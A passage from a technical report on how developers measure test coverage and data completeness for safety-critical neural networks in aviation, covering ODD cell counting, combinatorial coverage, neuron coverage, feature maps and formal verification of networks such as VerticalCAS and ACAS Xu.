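where τ is the time until the aircraft are closest, 100 feet is the vertical limit for a near mid-air collision, and 1,500 feet is the edge of the ODD. With ten seconds left, the aircraft can close a gap of 533 feet, so any gap above 633 feet is outside the limit. From about 26 seconds upwards, the limit includes the whole altitude range. The researchers also removed every encounter in which the system's own aircraft is already moving away, either below the intruder and descending or above it and climbing.

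In the fourth step, developers divide each parameter into bins, which should be narrower where small differences matter more for safety. For this demonstration, the researchers treated all parts of a range as equally important and used equal widths. An altitude bin spans 30 feet, slightly less than the height of an Airbus A320. They then collapsed two parameters into a single bin each:

| Parameter | Range | Bins | Bins after collapsing |
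|---|---|---|---|
| Relative altitude | −1,500 to 1,500 ft | 100 | 100 |
| Own vertical rate | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 32 | 32 |
| Intruder's vertical rate | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 32 | 1 |
| Time to closest approach | 0 to 60 s | 60 | 60 |
| Previous advisory | Nine advisories | 9 | 1 |
| Total cells | | 55,296,000 | 192,000 |

The rules from the third step reduce the 192,000 cells to 76,416.

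Finally, developers count how many of the remaining cells contain a test. The researchers used 1.97 million rows of data from their earlier simulations. These rows fell into 6,455 of the 192,000 cells, an average of about 300 rows per filled cell. They filled 2,001 of the 76,416 required cells, or 2.62%. The researchers had not designed the simulations to cover the ODD, so a low figure was to be expected. The list of 74,415 empty required cells is more useful, because developers can turn each one into the starting conditions for a new simulation. They would need fewer than 74,415 simulations, since a single encounter passes through many cells as the time runs down.

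### Does the reduction lose dangerous cases?

Stefani and colleagues report a 60% reduction "while preserving all safety-relevant combinations". That figure counts only the cells removed by the physical rules, which cut the total from 192,000 to 76,416. Collapsing the two parameters had already divided the number of cells by 288, a much larger reduction that physics doesn't justify.

Fixing the intruder's vertical rate is reasonable if the system only handles intruders in level flight, as the 2019 networks assume. But the study's ODD includes intruders that climb or descend at up to 3,200 feet per minute. If both aircraft move towards each other at that rate, they close the vertical gap twice as fast as when the intruder flies level, and the whole altitude range becomes relevant from about 13 seconds instead of 26. A developer who leaves out these encounters has narrowed the ODD and needs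 to monitor for them.

The researchers ignored the previous advisory because it serves to keep the advisories consistent and doesn't describe the positions of the aircraft. But the previous advisory also determines which of the nine networks runs, so a cell could count as covered when only one network had received an input from it. Some errors involve two advisories in a row, such as an order to climb followed by an order to descend, and a test that ignores the previous advisory can't detect them. Restoring both parameters would leave at least 22 million cells, even with the physical rules applied.

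The physical rules aren't entirely safe either. The rule on diverging aircraft removes exactly half of the cells because the gap is growing. But the gap will keep growing only if the aircraft continues as it is, and the network is used to advise pilots when to change course. Suppose the aircraft is 500 feet below an intruder and descending gently, with 20 seconds left before they meet. If the network wrongly outputs an order to climb at 1,500 feet per minute and the pilot responds at once, the aircraft will reach the intruder's altitude just as they meet. A complete set of tests should check that the network does not give that order.

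The altitude rule has a smaller fault at its edges. Keeping or removing each cell according to its midpoint gives exactly the total of 76,416. If the researchers did this, they removed the cell for gaps of 660 to 690 feet with 10 to 11 seconds left, because its midpoint is just outside the limit. Yet an aircraft 670 feet from the intruder's altitude, with 10.9 seconds left and closing at the maximum rate, would pass within 89 feet vertically. Keeping every cell that lies partly inside the limit would fix this and add only about 1,100 cells.

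For VerticalCAS, developers could avoid most of these problems by collapsing fewer parameters. Running a small network on 22 million inputs is feasible, and the safety-net study by the same group ran its networks at more than four million grid points. Collapsing parameters matters more when each test is a full simulated flight, which takes longer but also shows what happens after the advisory.

Whether the method works for large ODDs depends mainly on grouping parameters, which Stefani and colleagues did not try. An ODD with 20 parameters of ten bins each has 10^20 cells, and rules that remove 60% of them would still leave 4 × 10^19. Merging the 20 parameters into six would leave a million cells, but each merged parameter would then describe several conditions with only ten bins, and might hide the differences that cause failures. The researchers name a larger demonstration as the main next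 step.

The damage camera would also have parameters whose values have no natural order, such as the type of damage, which the method doesn't yet handle. Few exact physical laws connect the camera's conditions, so its developers would have to use estimated probabilities to remove unlikely combinations. The researchers allow this only if the certification authority accepts it.

### Covering combinations of a few parameters

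Another option is to cover every combination of bins from a few parameters at a time, which engineers call combinatorial or t-way coverage. With t = 2, this is the coverage of pairs that EASA suggests for performance tests under LM-16. In August 2026, Stefani and colleagues also described the completeness part of their work as pairwise coverage, although their April method requires every cell. The two criteria differ greatly in cost. These are the figures for the original VerticalCAS bins, before removing any combinations:

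| t | Combinations to cover | Fewest tests that could cover them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 233 | 100 |
| 2 | 19,280 | 6,000 |
| 3 | 703,216 | 192,000 |
| 4 | 11,074,560 | 6,144,000 |
| 5 (every cell) | 55,296,000 | 55,296,000 |

The parameters with the most bins determine the minimum number of tests. For pairs, these are relative altitude and time to closest approach, which have 100 × 60 = 6,000 combinations. Each test can cover only one of these combinations, so covering all pairs takes at least 6,000 tests.

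Pairwise coverage also scales well with the number of parameters. If ten parameters have ten bins each, about 840 random tests would miss, on average, only one of the 4,500 pairs of bins. With 20 parameters there are 19,000 pairs, but about 980 tests would achieve the same result. Those 980 tests would still leave nearly all of the 10^20 cells empty.

The case for a small t comes from ordinary software. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Cody, Lanus and colleagues, 2022) cites evidence that interactions among a limited number of components cause nearly all software failures. This makes sense for ordinary software because a fault often lies in code that runs only under certain conditions. If two conditions together trigger that code, any test that combines them will reach the fault.

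This is less clear for neural networks. A network calculates its output from weighted sums of all its inputs, so a failure may depend on many conditions together, or on a detail that no parameter describes. *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification Error* (2023) notes that other researchers have criticised the use of combinatorial coverage for deep learning. Pairwise evidence also supports less than an ODD normally guarantees. In the notation Werner and colleagues propose, including a value means the system can function with it under all combinations of the other included values.

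Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, has a different objection, which is that combinatorial tests can't measure how often a system fails in use because they ignore how common each condition is. Customers need to know that failure rate, since a neural network will always make some errors and one failed test doesn't prove that it is defective. Wiesbrock instead draws tests from a probability model of the ODD, using automatic trains as the example. The objection is a good reason not to report the pass rate on a pairwise test set as the system's accuracy, but it is much weaker when developers use combinations to find gaps in their data.

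Such gaps can lead a classifier to learn the wrong feature. Slides by Lanus, Lee and Freeman (2024) describe a classifier meant to tell huskies from wolves that had learned to detect snow instead, because its training data had no huskies in snow. Checking each parameter separately would have found nothing missing, since the data included both huskies and snow. Counting pairs of parameter values, with the correct label as one of the parameters, would have revealed the gap.

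The best-known evidence for images comes from models trained to detect aircraft in satellite pictures of California. *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets* describes two datasets, one with 21,151 images and the other with 10,849. A model trained on the larger set lost accuracy on the smaller one, but a model trained on the smaller set did just as well on the larger one. According to slides by Lanus and colleagues, the larger set, from Southern California, contained 83% of the possible combinations, while the smaller set, from Northern California, contained 93%.

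The researchers also measured the share of combinations in one dataset that were missing from the other, which they call set difference combinatorial coverage. The Southern images lacked 12% of the combinations in the Northern images, while the Northern images lacked 2% of those in the Southern images. This matches the direction in which accuracy fell, but it is weak evidence because there were only two possible directions and the Northern images may simply have been harder. The case is stronger because models were also more accurate on test images whose combinations all appeared in training, and because retraining a model on a few images that filled the gaps raised its accuracy more than retraining it on the same number of random images.

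In a later experiment, Lanus and colleagues tested which conditions developers need to cover. They used another set of satellite images, RarePlanes, and trained models with and without particular values of five conditions. Leaving out values made a clear difference for hour of day and biome (the type of natural landscape), but had no detectable effect for camera angle. The results for image resolution and season were borderline, and would not be significant after a strict correction for testing five conditions at once. Such experiments could guide the grouping step in the DLR method by showing which parameters developers can merge or divide more coarsely. But a condition with no detectable effect in one dataset might still matter in another.

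Images need tags before anyone can count the combinations of features in them. *Leveraging combinatorial testing for safety-critical computer vision datasets* starts from a model of environmental features and uses it both to generate test sets and to find gaps in existing data.

### Alternatives to counting cells

Several groups have tried to measure or reduce the ODD in other ways. Stefani and colleagues review work by Hirschle and colleagues on three geometric measures, by Weissensteiner and colleagues on clustering, by Höhndorf and colleagues on dependencies, and by Schäfer and Cichon on dividing the ODD. The methods make different assumptions and cope differently with extra parameters:

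| Approach | What developers have to assume | What happens with more parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Test every cell | The bins are narrow enough and the removed cells are harmless | The number of cells multiplies |
| Test combinations of t parameters | Failures don't depend on more than t conditions | The work grows slowly for small t |
| Convex hull | Gaps between tests don't matter | The hull becomes very slow to calculate |
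| Spheres around tests | A result also holds within a chosen distance | Each sphere fills a tiny share of the ODD |
| Kernel density | The chosen smoothing width suits the data | The estimate needs far more data |
| Adaptive clustering | Scenarios in one cluster behave alike | Distances become less informative |
| Vine copulas | The data reveal which combinations are unlikely | There are more dependencies to estimate, and just as many cells |
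| Micro-ODDs | Evidence from small domains adds up to evidence for the whole | There are more small domains to test |

If coverage is measured by the convex hull of the data, any hole in the middle counts as covered, and adding tests inside the hull, however many, does not change the result.

Placing a sphere around each test deals with the holes but makes the result depend on the radius. If the radius is too large, the measured coverage can exceed 100%, for instance because spheres extend beyond the edge of the ODD. With many parameters, even very large spheres cover little. A sphere that stretches across the full range of every parameter fills 79% of a two-parameter ODD, 16% with five parameters and 0.25% with ten. With 20 parameters, developers would need at least 40 million such spheres to cover the ODD, even though each one would apply a single test result to both the lowest and highest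 values of a parameter.

Hirschle and colleagues found kernel density estimation more promising because it scales better and can locate regions with few data points. It is useful for deciding where to test next but less suitable for proving completeness, since accurate density estimates need a lot of data when there are many parameters, and a low density doesn't mean a cell is empty.

Weissensteiner and colleagues reduce the number of tests by clustering similar driving scenarios within set boundary conditions. This can save a lot of work when all the scenarios in a cluster require the same behaviour. Stefani and colleagues object that the method doesn't account for interactions between parameters, so two scenarios might share a cluster even though one combines conditions in a dangerous way.

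Vine copulas model how parameters depend on each other by joining them in pairs. The number of pairs grows from 45 for ten parameters to 190 for 20. Höhndorf and colleagues used vine copulas to ignore implausible combinations of parameters and to estimate the probability of failure more efficiently. Ignoring these combinations helps if an authority lets developers leave out very unlikely conditions. If every cell needs a test regardless of its probability, copulas can only help developers decide which cells to test first.

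Schäfer and Cichon divide an ODD into small parts called micro-ODDs. Within each part, they represent objects as generic volumes instead of listing every kind of object, and then build the argument for the whole ODD from the parts. Any reduction in the number of cells has to come from the generic volumes, because dividing the ODD doesn't reduce it on its own. But dividing the ODD could help when developers reuse a system. EASA applies its coverage objectives, DM-08 and LM-16, to every reuse of an approved model, for example at a different airport. With micro-ODDs, the developers might only have to test the parts that are new.

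In the ForMuLA project, EASA and Collins Aerospace proposed a simpler check that divides the ODD into subspaces and confirms that each contains enough examples. According to Stefani and colleagues, the project tried this only on combinations of mission pattern and operating environment, judged the result by eye, and didn't specify how finely to divide the ODD. The project also suggested Latin hypercube sampling, which cuts each parameter's range into as many slices as there are tests and uses every slice once. This guarantees coverage of each parameter separately, but not of pairs of parameters.

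### Deriving the ODD from recorded data

All of these methods start from an ODD that someone has already defined. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) instead presents autoSAFE, a tool that derives the ODD from recorded conditions. This could help with older or complex systems that nobody has fully described.

The tool places a smooth bump, α_i, over each recorded point. The bump's height is 1 at the point itself and falls towards 0 with distance. A new set of conditions, x, gets the combined score

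α(x) = 1 − (1 − α_1(x)) × (1 − α_2(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x))

and counts as inside the ODD if the score reaches a threshold. Developers choose how many valid conditions they are willing to exclude by mistake, such as 10%, and the tool sets the threshold using recorded points that it has held back. They can also supply points that must stay outside.

The autoSAFE result follows the shape of the data much more closely than a convex hull does. The researchers cut a region out of their VerticalCAS data and tested both methods on points from it. The hull wrongly accepted 54.7% of the points and autoSAFE 4.2%. Giving autoSAFE points from the region as examples to exclude reduced its rate to 0.55%.

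On the full VerticalCAS data, with more than 620,000 recorded points, over 99% of the conditions that autoSAFE accepted were inside the known ODD. But it accepted only about 60% of the validation points inside the ODD, even though the researchers had placed half of all validation points close to recorded ones. The simulations had not covered large parts of the ODD. The tool also performed poorly in a test with five parameters and sparse data. At a fixed threshold, the overlap between the derived ODD and the true one was at most 3% with the recommended bump width, and up to 59% with a different one.

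Defining the ODD as the conditions developers have recorded is also circular, because their data will then cover it almost by definition. The conditions that the VerticalCAS simulations never included would disappear from the requirement, and the coverage figure would rise without any new tests. Christensen and colleagues add that unsafe conditions stay in the derived ODD if they occur in the recordings, and that the tool isn't meant to replace expert knowledge. A developer could compare the derived ODD with an expert's, since any difference points to missing data or to a condition that the expert overlooked.

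### Conditions that nobody listed

A parameter missing from the ODD has no bins, so counting cells or combinations cannot reveal the omission. If the developers of the damage camera leave lens scratches out of the ODD, they can reach 100% coverage by testing only unscratched lenses. Werner and colleagues explain that an ODD description treats unlisted conditions as having no effect on the system. Developers have to validate that assumption, in practice by asking experts to review the list.

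Listing conditions systematically makes omissions less likely. Werner and colleagues sort conditions into fixed surroundings, the environment, moving objects, and influences from other parts of the system. They also record the sensor that supplies each value, which might prompt someone to consider the lens.

Recorded driving data can partly show coverage. *What Did I Learn?* (2025) describes two measures by De Gelder and colleagues for automated driving: how much of the ODD the recorded scenarios cover, and how much of the recorded driving fits the developers' catalogue of scenarios. If 3% of the recordings fit no category, the catalogue is incomplete. The second measure can reveal an unexpected manoeuvre, but not a condition that the sensors don't register.

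Developers can also look for unexpected sensitivities directly. EASA suggests meeting its robustness objective, LM-13, with test cases from outside the ODD and "adversarial" cases that aren't based on the requirements but may still disrupt the system. A failure in one of these could point to a condition that belongs on the list.

### What one test in a cell proves

A cell counts as covered whether the system passes or fails its test. The VerticalCAS networks from 2019 agreed with the original table 94.9% of the time. If that rate held across the 76,416 required cells, testing each cell once would give 100% coverage and about 3,900 wrong advisories.

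A correct result for one test doesn't show that the system is correct throughout the cell. Stefani and colleagues compare this with a model from conventional software testing, in which a test reveals a fault only if it runs the faulty code, the fault corrupts the program's state, and the corruption reaches the output. Putting a test in a cell meets only the first condition.

In VerticalCAS, each cell spans 30 feet of altitude, 200 feet per minute of vertical rate and one second, and the correct advisory can change within it. If a network is wrong in a tenth of a cell, a single test at a random point in that cell has a 90% chance of missing the error. A 95% chance of finding it would take 29 random tests per cell, or 2.2 million in all.

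## Can coverage be measured for images and speech?

Counting tests per cell requires every test to have a value for each ODD parameter. Photographs and recordings have no such values until someone assigns them. They come only with pixel values or sound samples, which make poor ODD parameters because their ranges don't separate conditions inside the ODD from conditions outside it. A pixel can have any value from 0 to 255 whether the image shows a dent, a cat or random noise. Both pixel values and sound samples can also change when the content doesn't. If a radio recording starts a hundredth of a second later, nearly every sample has a new value but the words are the same.

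Developers can replace pixels and audio samples with descriptions chosen by people, with positions in a learned representation, or with a record of which parts of the network each input activates. The MLEAP Consortium tried all three, along with two statistics computed directly from the raw values.

### Statistics of the raw values

Principal component analysis (PCA) plots data along the directions in which they vary most, and the Consortium hoped that empty areas in the plot would indicate missing data. It first plotted the ACAS Xu tables, which should be complete, and expected evenly spread points. Half of the plot was even, but the other half had clear gaps.

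The gaps probably come from the spacing of the tables, since most variables take only a few values, such as 39 distances and 12 speeds. The units may also have contributed, because distances go up to about 185,000 feet while angles range only from −3.14 to 3.14, and PCA gives more weight to variables with larger spreads unless they are rescaled. A single direction accounted for nearly all the variation, as expected without rescaling, and the Consortium listed checking the scaling as unfinished work.

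The Consortium cut each marked dent or lightning strike out of the damage photographs, converted it to greyscale and padded it to a common size. Padding made up about 75% of a typical cut-out. The dents spread fairly evenly over the plot, but the lightning strikes were so scattered that covering their area evenly would have taken tens of thousands of examples. Adding 20 altered copies of each lightning example filled much of the gap, and the Consortium took this as a sign of better completeness. But the copies contain no new aircraft, airfield or type of strike, so a measure that improves this much when they are added is a poor measure of completeness.

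Entropy has a similar weakness. The damage photographs had an average entropy of about 7, and the highest value was close to 8. The Consortium concluded that the images were simple because these figures were far below the ceilings of 19.6 and 23.9 it had calculated from the number of pixels. But if the entropy calculation used 256 brightness levels, the ceiling is log₂(256) = 8 for an image of any size, and the photographs are close to it. The highest value was near 8 for both image sizes, which is consistent with the use of 256 levels.

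Entropy calculated this way depends on how often each brightness occurs, not where, so shuffling a photograph's pixels doesn't change its entropy. In the farm robotics data, one team used an ordinary camera and another used a multispectral camera that produced false colours. Their images had similar entropy, and the Consortium suggested that one set could count as representative of the other. But a classifier trained on green leaves could still fail on leaves of another colour.

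### Descriptions chosen by people

*Developing trustworthy AI applications with foundation models* (Mock, Schmidt and colleagues, 2024) recommends extending the operational design domain (ODD) beyond driving, to give the input space a "semantic structure" that developers can search systematically for weaknesses. Tags for properties such as weather, camera angle or accent can supply that structure.

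The Consortium got its best results on speech by searching tags. The radio recordings were tagged with the speaker's gender, role and accent, so the Consortium could search for combinations with too few examples. It found that the data had too few women with Italian, Portuguese or Chinese accents.

The tags also allowed a comparison with outside figures. Women spoke in 25% of 75,836 recordings, although they make up 4.9% of pilots, air traffic controllers and maintenance technicians. Separating the roles explains most of the difference. Women spoke in 5.6% of the pilots' recordings, close to the reference figure of about 5%, but in 49.5% of the controllers' recordings, against a reference of 20%. The Consortium found no reference figures for accents, so it could not judge their proportions.

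Another test used VoxCrim, a set of 8,338 clips from French television and radio that researchers had collected to assess systems for identifying criminals by voice. All the speakers whose occupation the Consortium could establish belonged to the same occupational group, out of six national groups, and the set included no teenagers. Nobody could have found either gap from the sound samples.

The damage photographs had too few tags for this kind of search. Tagging thousands of images by hand is slow, so developers may want to use a vision-language model, which relates images to text. Mock and colleagues explain that one such model, CLIP, learned to predict whether an image and a caption appear together on a website. A developer could score how well each photograph matches the caption "aircraft panel outdoors at night" and tag those with high scores.

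Even a small tagging error rate can make coverage counts unreliable for rare conditions. Suppose a dataset has 100,000 photographs, none taken outdoors at night, and the model wrongly tags 1% of them as outdoor night scenes. The empty cell then appears to contain 1,000 photographs. If the dataset had 200 real outdoor night photographs and the model found 95% of them, 84% of the photographs with that tag would still be wrong. Errors also accumulate across tags. With ten tags per photograph, each correct 95% of the time and independent of the others, only 60% of photographs would be assigned to the right cell.

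A missed tag can make a covered cell look empty and lead the developers to take unnecessary photographs, while a false tag can hide a real gap. Reviewers should therefore start with the cells that have the fewest photographs. They only have to find one genuine example in each cell.

### Distances in a learned representation

Tags leave out anything that nobody thought to tag. A learned representation needs no list of tags, because it usually places similar inputs close together. Mock and colleagues say these representations are typically at least 512 numbers long. Dividing each of 512 numbers into only two bins would give about 10^154 cells, so tools mostly use distances or clusters instead.

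A coverage check is circular if its representation comes from the network under test. The representation consists of the numbers r(x) that the network produces from input x. If the network does not respond to some feature, r(x) is the same for two inputs that differ only in that feature. Any coverage figure calculated from r is then the same whether the dataset contains both inputs or just one.

Suppose the damage camera's network reduces every mark to two numbers, length and brightness, with ten bins each. A crack and a scratch of equal length and brightness fall in the same cell. A dataset with thousands of scratches and no cracks could fill all 100 cells, and adding cracks would not change the coverage figure.

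A network can safely ignore a feature that doesn't affect the right answer. A damage detector, for example, should give the same result on blue and white paint. But if a crack grounds the aircraft and a scratch does not, a network that represents them the same way will get one of them wrong, and a coverage measure based on that representation cannot reveal the missing data.

The Consortium saw a partial version of this problem with Cleanlab, which looks for near-duplicates by measuring distances in a network's second-to-last layer. In tests on the same images, the near-duplicates it found looked alike to a person when the network classified 97% of handwritten digits correctly, but included zeros paired with ones when the network classified only 75% correctly.

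The learned feature space method did worse on aircraft than on digits. For digits, it picked out images on the border between two classes, which people could inspect. The lightning detector had only one class, so there was no border to examine. For dents, the network's top two predictions were usually overlapping boxes around the same dent, and the Consortium could not define a borderline case. The Consortium called the results inconclusive.

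One response is to take the representation from an independent model, ideally a large one trained on varied data. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for this. It describes Input Domain Coverage, a method in which a separate network learns to compress the inputs into a few features. Developers then measure how well the tests cover combinations of those features, and this measure correlates strongly with the number of faults the tests find.

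An independent model avoids the blind spots of the tested network but has blind spots of its own. The Consortium's speech experiments show how much the choice of model matters. The Consortium first used an encoder (the part of a speech system that turns sound into numbers) called E2ESLU to compare a set of three voice commands with an exact copy of that set. The similarity score should have been 100%, but three runs gave 85%, 88% and 66%, apparently because the encoder produced different numbers each time it processed the same clip.

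The Consortium then tried three better-known encoders on two new sets of three commands. The sets had the same meanings in different words, such as "Fetch my shoes" and "Go get me my shoes". It ran the comparison ten times with each encoder:

| Encoder | Average similarity | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wav2Vec2 | 86% | 76% | 91% |
| HuBERT | 66% | 63% | 71% |
| SpeechT5 | 52% | 44% | 59% |

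The same six clips could therefore count as very similar or only half similar, depending on the encoder. Simpler distance measures, applied to every layer of all three encoders, did not consistently match commands with the same meaning. Comparing three clips with three others took ten minutes on a laptop, which made the score too slow for real datasets. The Consortium dropped similarity, PCA and entropy for the radio recordings and concluded that these representations contained no information about meaning.

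Six clips are too few to rank the encoders, and the goal is debatable. A transcription system has to write different words for "Fetch my shoes" and "Go get me my shoes", so a representation that separates them may be the right one for checking its training data. The Consortium also rejected encoders that capture voice characteristics because it was interested in the content of the messages, but someone checking coverage of accents might want those encoders.

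Choosing an encoder therefore means deciding which differences count, much as choosing ODD parameters does, but the choice of encoder is harder for an outsider to review. Developers can test an encoder with pairs of inputs that differ in one known respect, such as the same panel photographed by day and by night. If the representation doesn't separate the day and night photographs, developers can't use it to detect a lack of night photographs. The test works only for differences that someone has thought of, so developers still need part of the list that the representation was supposed to replace.

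### Counting the neurons that tests activate

Programmers measure how much of a program's code their tests run. This says little about a neural network, because nearly every input runs the same code. For most of the networks that Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, examined, one random input was enough to reach 100% code coverage. They proposed counting neurons, the network's individual computing units, instead:

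neuron coverage = neurons with an output above t for at least one test / all neurons

The threshold t is often zero. In the paper's example, a picture of a red car activates five of a network's eight neurons, so coverage is 62.5%. If a picture of a face then activates four neurons, two of them new, coverage rises to 87.5%. A third picture that activates only neurons already counted adds nothing, even if the network misclassifies it. (The formula printed in the paper requires every test to activate the neuron, but the algorithm counts a neuron once any test does.)

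DeepXplore generates new tests from several networks that do the same job:

1. Take an unlabelled picture that all the networks classify the same way.
2. Pick one network at random, and a neuron that no test has activated yet.
3. Change the picture slightly to lower that network's confidence in the original answer, keep the other networks' confidence high, and raise the neuron's output.
4. Undo any change that would make the picture unrealistic, for instance by allowing only overall changes in brightness.
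5. Repeat until the networks disagree, then save the picture and update the list of activated neurons.

When the networks disagree, at least one must be wrong, so the test doesn't need a human label. Pei and colleagues applied the method to 15 networks and found thousands of errors. In one, a driving network steered into a guardrail after the picture became slightly darker. The generated tests also reached 34.4% higher neuron coverage on average than the same number of random ones. But the algorithm searches for disagreement and coverage at once, so its success doesn't show that tests with higher coverage find more errors. Harel-Canada and colleagues reported in 2020 that raising neuron coverage doesn't necessarily reveal more faults.

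The MLEAP Consortium used neuron coverage to compare datasets. On handwritten digits, coverage was almost identical for 6,000 validation images and 10,000 test images at every threshold. Between thresholds of about 0.3 and 0.5, misclassified images activated more neurons than correctly classified ones, which might help to flag difficult inputs. The Consortium then compared three test photographs of lightning strikes with six validation photographs, found similar patterns, and suggested that the datasets were representative of each other. That is far too few photographs to support this conclusion.

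Later researchers tried to make the measure more demanding. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes two such tools, DeepCT and TensorFuzz. DeepCT counts combinations of neurons within a layer. TensorFuzz counts clusters of outputs and starts a new cluster when an output is far enough from the existing ones. Both still depend on settings the developer chooses, such as the size of the combinations or the distance required to start a new cluster.

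A newer measure, NeuraL Coverage (NLC), avoids such settings by measuring how widely the neurons' outputs vary, alone and together. Kim and colleagues object that it doesn't behave like coverage, because adding tests can lower the score. If two tests give a neuron outputs of +10 and −10, the variance is 100, but adding tests with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5. NLC's designers suggested updating the score only when it rises, but then the result depends on the order of the tests. Running the +5 and −5 tests first gives a final score of 62.5 instead of 100. In experiments, changing the order lowered the score by up to 10.42%. NLC also has no maximum, so a developer can't use it to decide when to stop testing.

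Kim and colleagues also argue against judging coverage measures by how strongly they respond to faults. A test set containing only rare, difficult inputs may expose many faults while covering little of normal use. This is a fair defence of coverage as a goal, but it leaves developers without an easy way to tell whether a particular measure is any good.

The evidence from language models is mostly discouraging. In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) applied various neuron coverage measures to several kinds of transformer models. Inputs designed to cause errors added only 0.32% more coverage than inputs with ordinary noise. Coverage apparently rises with any unfamiliar input, whether or not the model gets it wrong.

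The coverage measures were better at tracking variety. Coverage rose with the diversity of the test inputs in 26 of 33 configurations, and with the balance of categories in 30. When Ren and colleagues used coverage to guide how new tests were created, the number of error-causing inputs rose only slightly, by 4.56% according to the paper's abstract and 3.35% according to its introduction. They recommend combining several measures and weighing the benefit against the computation required, which is considerable for large models.

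A developer could therefore use neuron coverage to notice that a new batch of photographs adds little variety. Neuron coverage is much less useful as evidence of completeness, because there is no agreed way to relate a neuron to the ODD. If 10% of the damage camera's neurons remain inactive, nobody can tell from that figure whether to photograph more aircraft at night or more dents near rivets.

### Searching for failures across readable features

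Feature maps avoid this problem by showing failures in terms people can understand. *Exposing and Explaining Misbehaviours of Deep Learning Systems* (Zohdinasab, 2024) presents DeepHyperion-CS, a tool that makes these maps. Experts first choose a few features, such as the thickness and slant of the strokes in handwritten digits, and a way to measure them. Each feature becomes an axis divided into bins, so a map with two axes of 25 bins each has 625 cells.

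The tool generates inputs, measures their features and uses these to place each input in a cell of a map. In each cell, it keeps the input that makes the system fail or comes closest to doing so. It then alters stored inputs to produce new ones, favouring those whose earlier variants contributed most to exploring the map. The finished map might show that a classifier fails on thick digits only when they slant to the left. In Zohdinasab's experiments, the tool found failures across a wider range of features than earlier test generators did.

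A related tool, DeepAtash, searches for many different failures within one chosen part of the map. This is useful when a deployed system meets conditions that were rare or absent during development. A version for driving, where each test needs a slow simulation, is called DeepAtash-LR and first uses a faster model to predict which tests are worth running. Retraining on the resulting inputs improved the systems on the targeted conditions without making them worse elsewhere.

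Choosing the features and building a generator that can change them realistically take considerable expert work. DeepTheia automates both tasks. It takes the features from what a neural network has learned about the subject and uses diffusion models to alter the images. People generally judged that images from the same cell belonged together. However, the features again come from a network, so a difference the network doesn't detect can't become an axis.

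Readable features don't always lead to useful explanations either. Zohdinasab compared feature maps with two other explanation methods in 48 questionnaires, and in 28% of cases the respondents found none of the explanations useful.

If developers had a generator that produced realistic dents, they could build a map for the damage camera with dent size and light angle as its axes. If the system failed in a cell, they would know which photographs to collect. A cell without a failure is harder to interpret, since the system may work well there or the search may have stopped too early. An empty cell is also ambiguous, because that combination of dent size and light angle may be impossible in reality or just difficult for the generator to produce.

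## How far do mathematical guarantees about neural networks scale?

A proof covers every input in a region, whereas a search that finds no failures could still have missed one. Programs that look for such proofs, called verifiers, now handle the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks within two minutes. They have also proved limited properties of an image classifier with 138 million weights.

### Proving a property of two neurons

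Most verifiers were designed around ReLUs (rectified linear units). A ReLU adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive, or zero if it is not. Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, use a network with two ReLUs as an example. Its inputs, x₁ and x₂, can each take any value from 0 to 1:

z₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

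z₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

output = z₁ + z₂

Suppose a developer wants to prove that the output never exceeds 2.2. The simplest method, interval bounds, tracks the range each quantity can lie in. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between 0 and 2, and x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1. That puts z₁ between 0 and 2 and z₂ between 0 and 1, so the output is at most 3. This limit is correct but too loose to prove the property, because the method ignores that z₁ and z₂ depend on the same inputs. They can't both reach their maximums, since z₁ = 2 requires x₂ = 1 and z₂ = 1 requires x₂ = 0.

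CROWN, a method that Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) describe in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, keeps each limit as a formula in the original inputs. It replaces the bent graph of a ReLU with straight lines above and below it. The line above z₂ is (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2, which gives

output ≤ (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 = 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 0.5 ≤ 2.5

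The limit is lower but still above 2.2, so the verifier splits the problem into two cases. If x₁ is at least x₂, then z₂ = x₁ − x₂ and the output is 2x₁, which is at most 2. If x₁ is less than x₂, then z₂ = 0 and the output is x₁ + x₂, which is less than 2. This proves the property in both cases.

Only z₂ needed a split, because x₁ + x₂ is never negative. In larger networks, each ReLU whose sum can be either positive or negative may double the number of cases. An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, so the worst case is 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, cases.

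In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues avoided most of these splits with Reluplex, which extends the simplex method for solving linear constraints. Reluplex lets a ReLU's output be temporarily inconsistent with its input, then repairs the inconsistency, and splits into cases only when repairs keep failing. Katz and colleagues used it to check ten properties of the 45 ACAS Xu networks. The checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished.

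They also proved that the general problem is NP-complete, by showing that a ReLU network can encode any 3-SAT puzzle. Solving such a puzzle means determining whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of logical conditions. For the hardest puzzles, every known method takes time that grows exponentially with puzzle size, but many practical cases are much easier. Four verifiers solved all 100 networks in a recent test set built from 3-SAT puzzles with up to 100 variables.

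### What verifiers could do in 2026

That test set comes from VNN-COMP, an annual competition for verifiers. The leading tools use a method called branch and bound. They calculate limits on the network's output, and if these are inconclusive, they divide the problem and try again on each part. They continue until they find a proof or a counterexample, or run out of time.

A tool can divide the input region or split a ReLU into its two cases. Dividing the region works well with few inputs, since halving the range of each of five inputs creates only 32 parts. With 150,528 inputs, the number of parts would have more than 45,000 digits, so tools for image networks usually split ReLUs.

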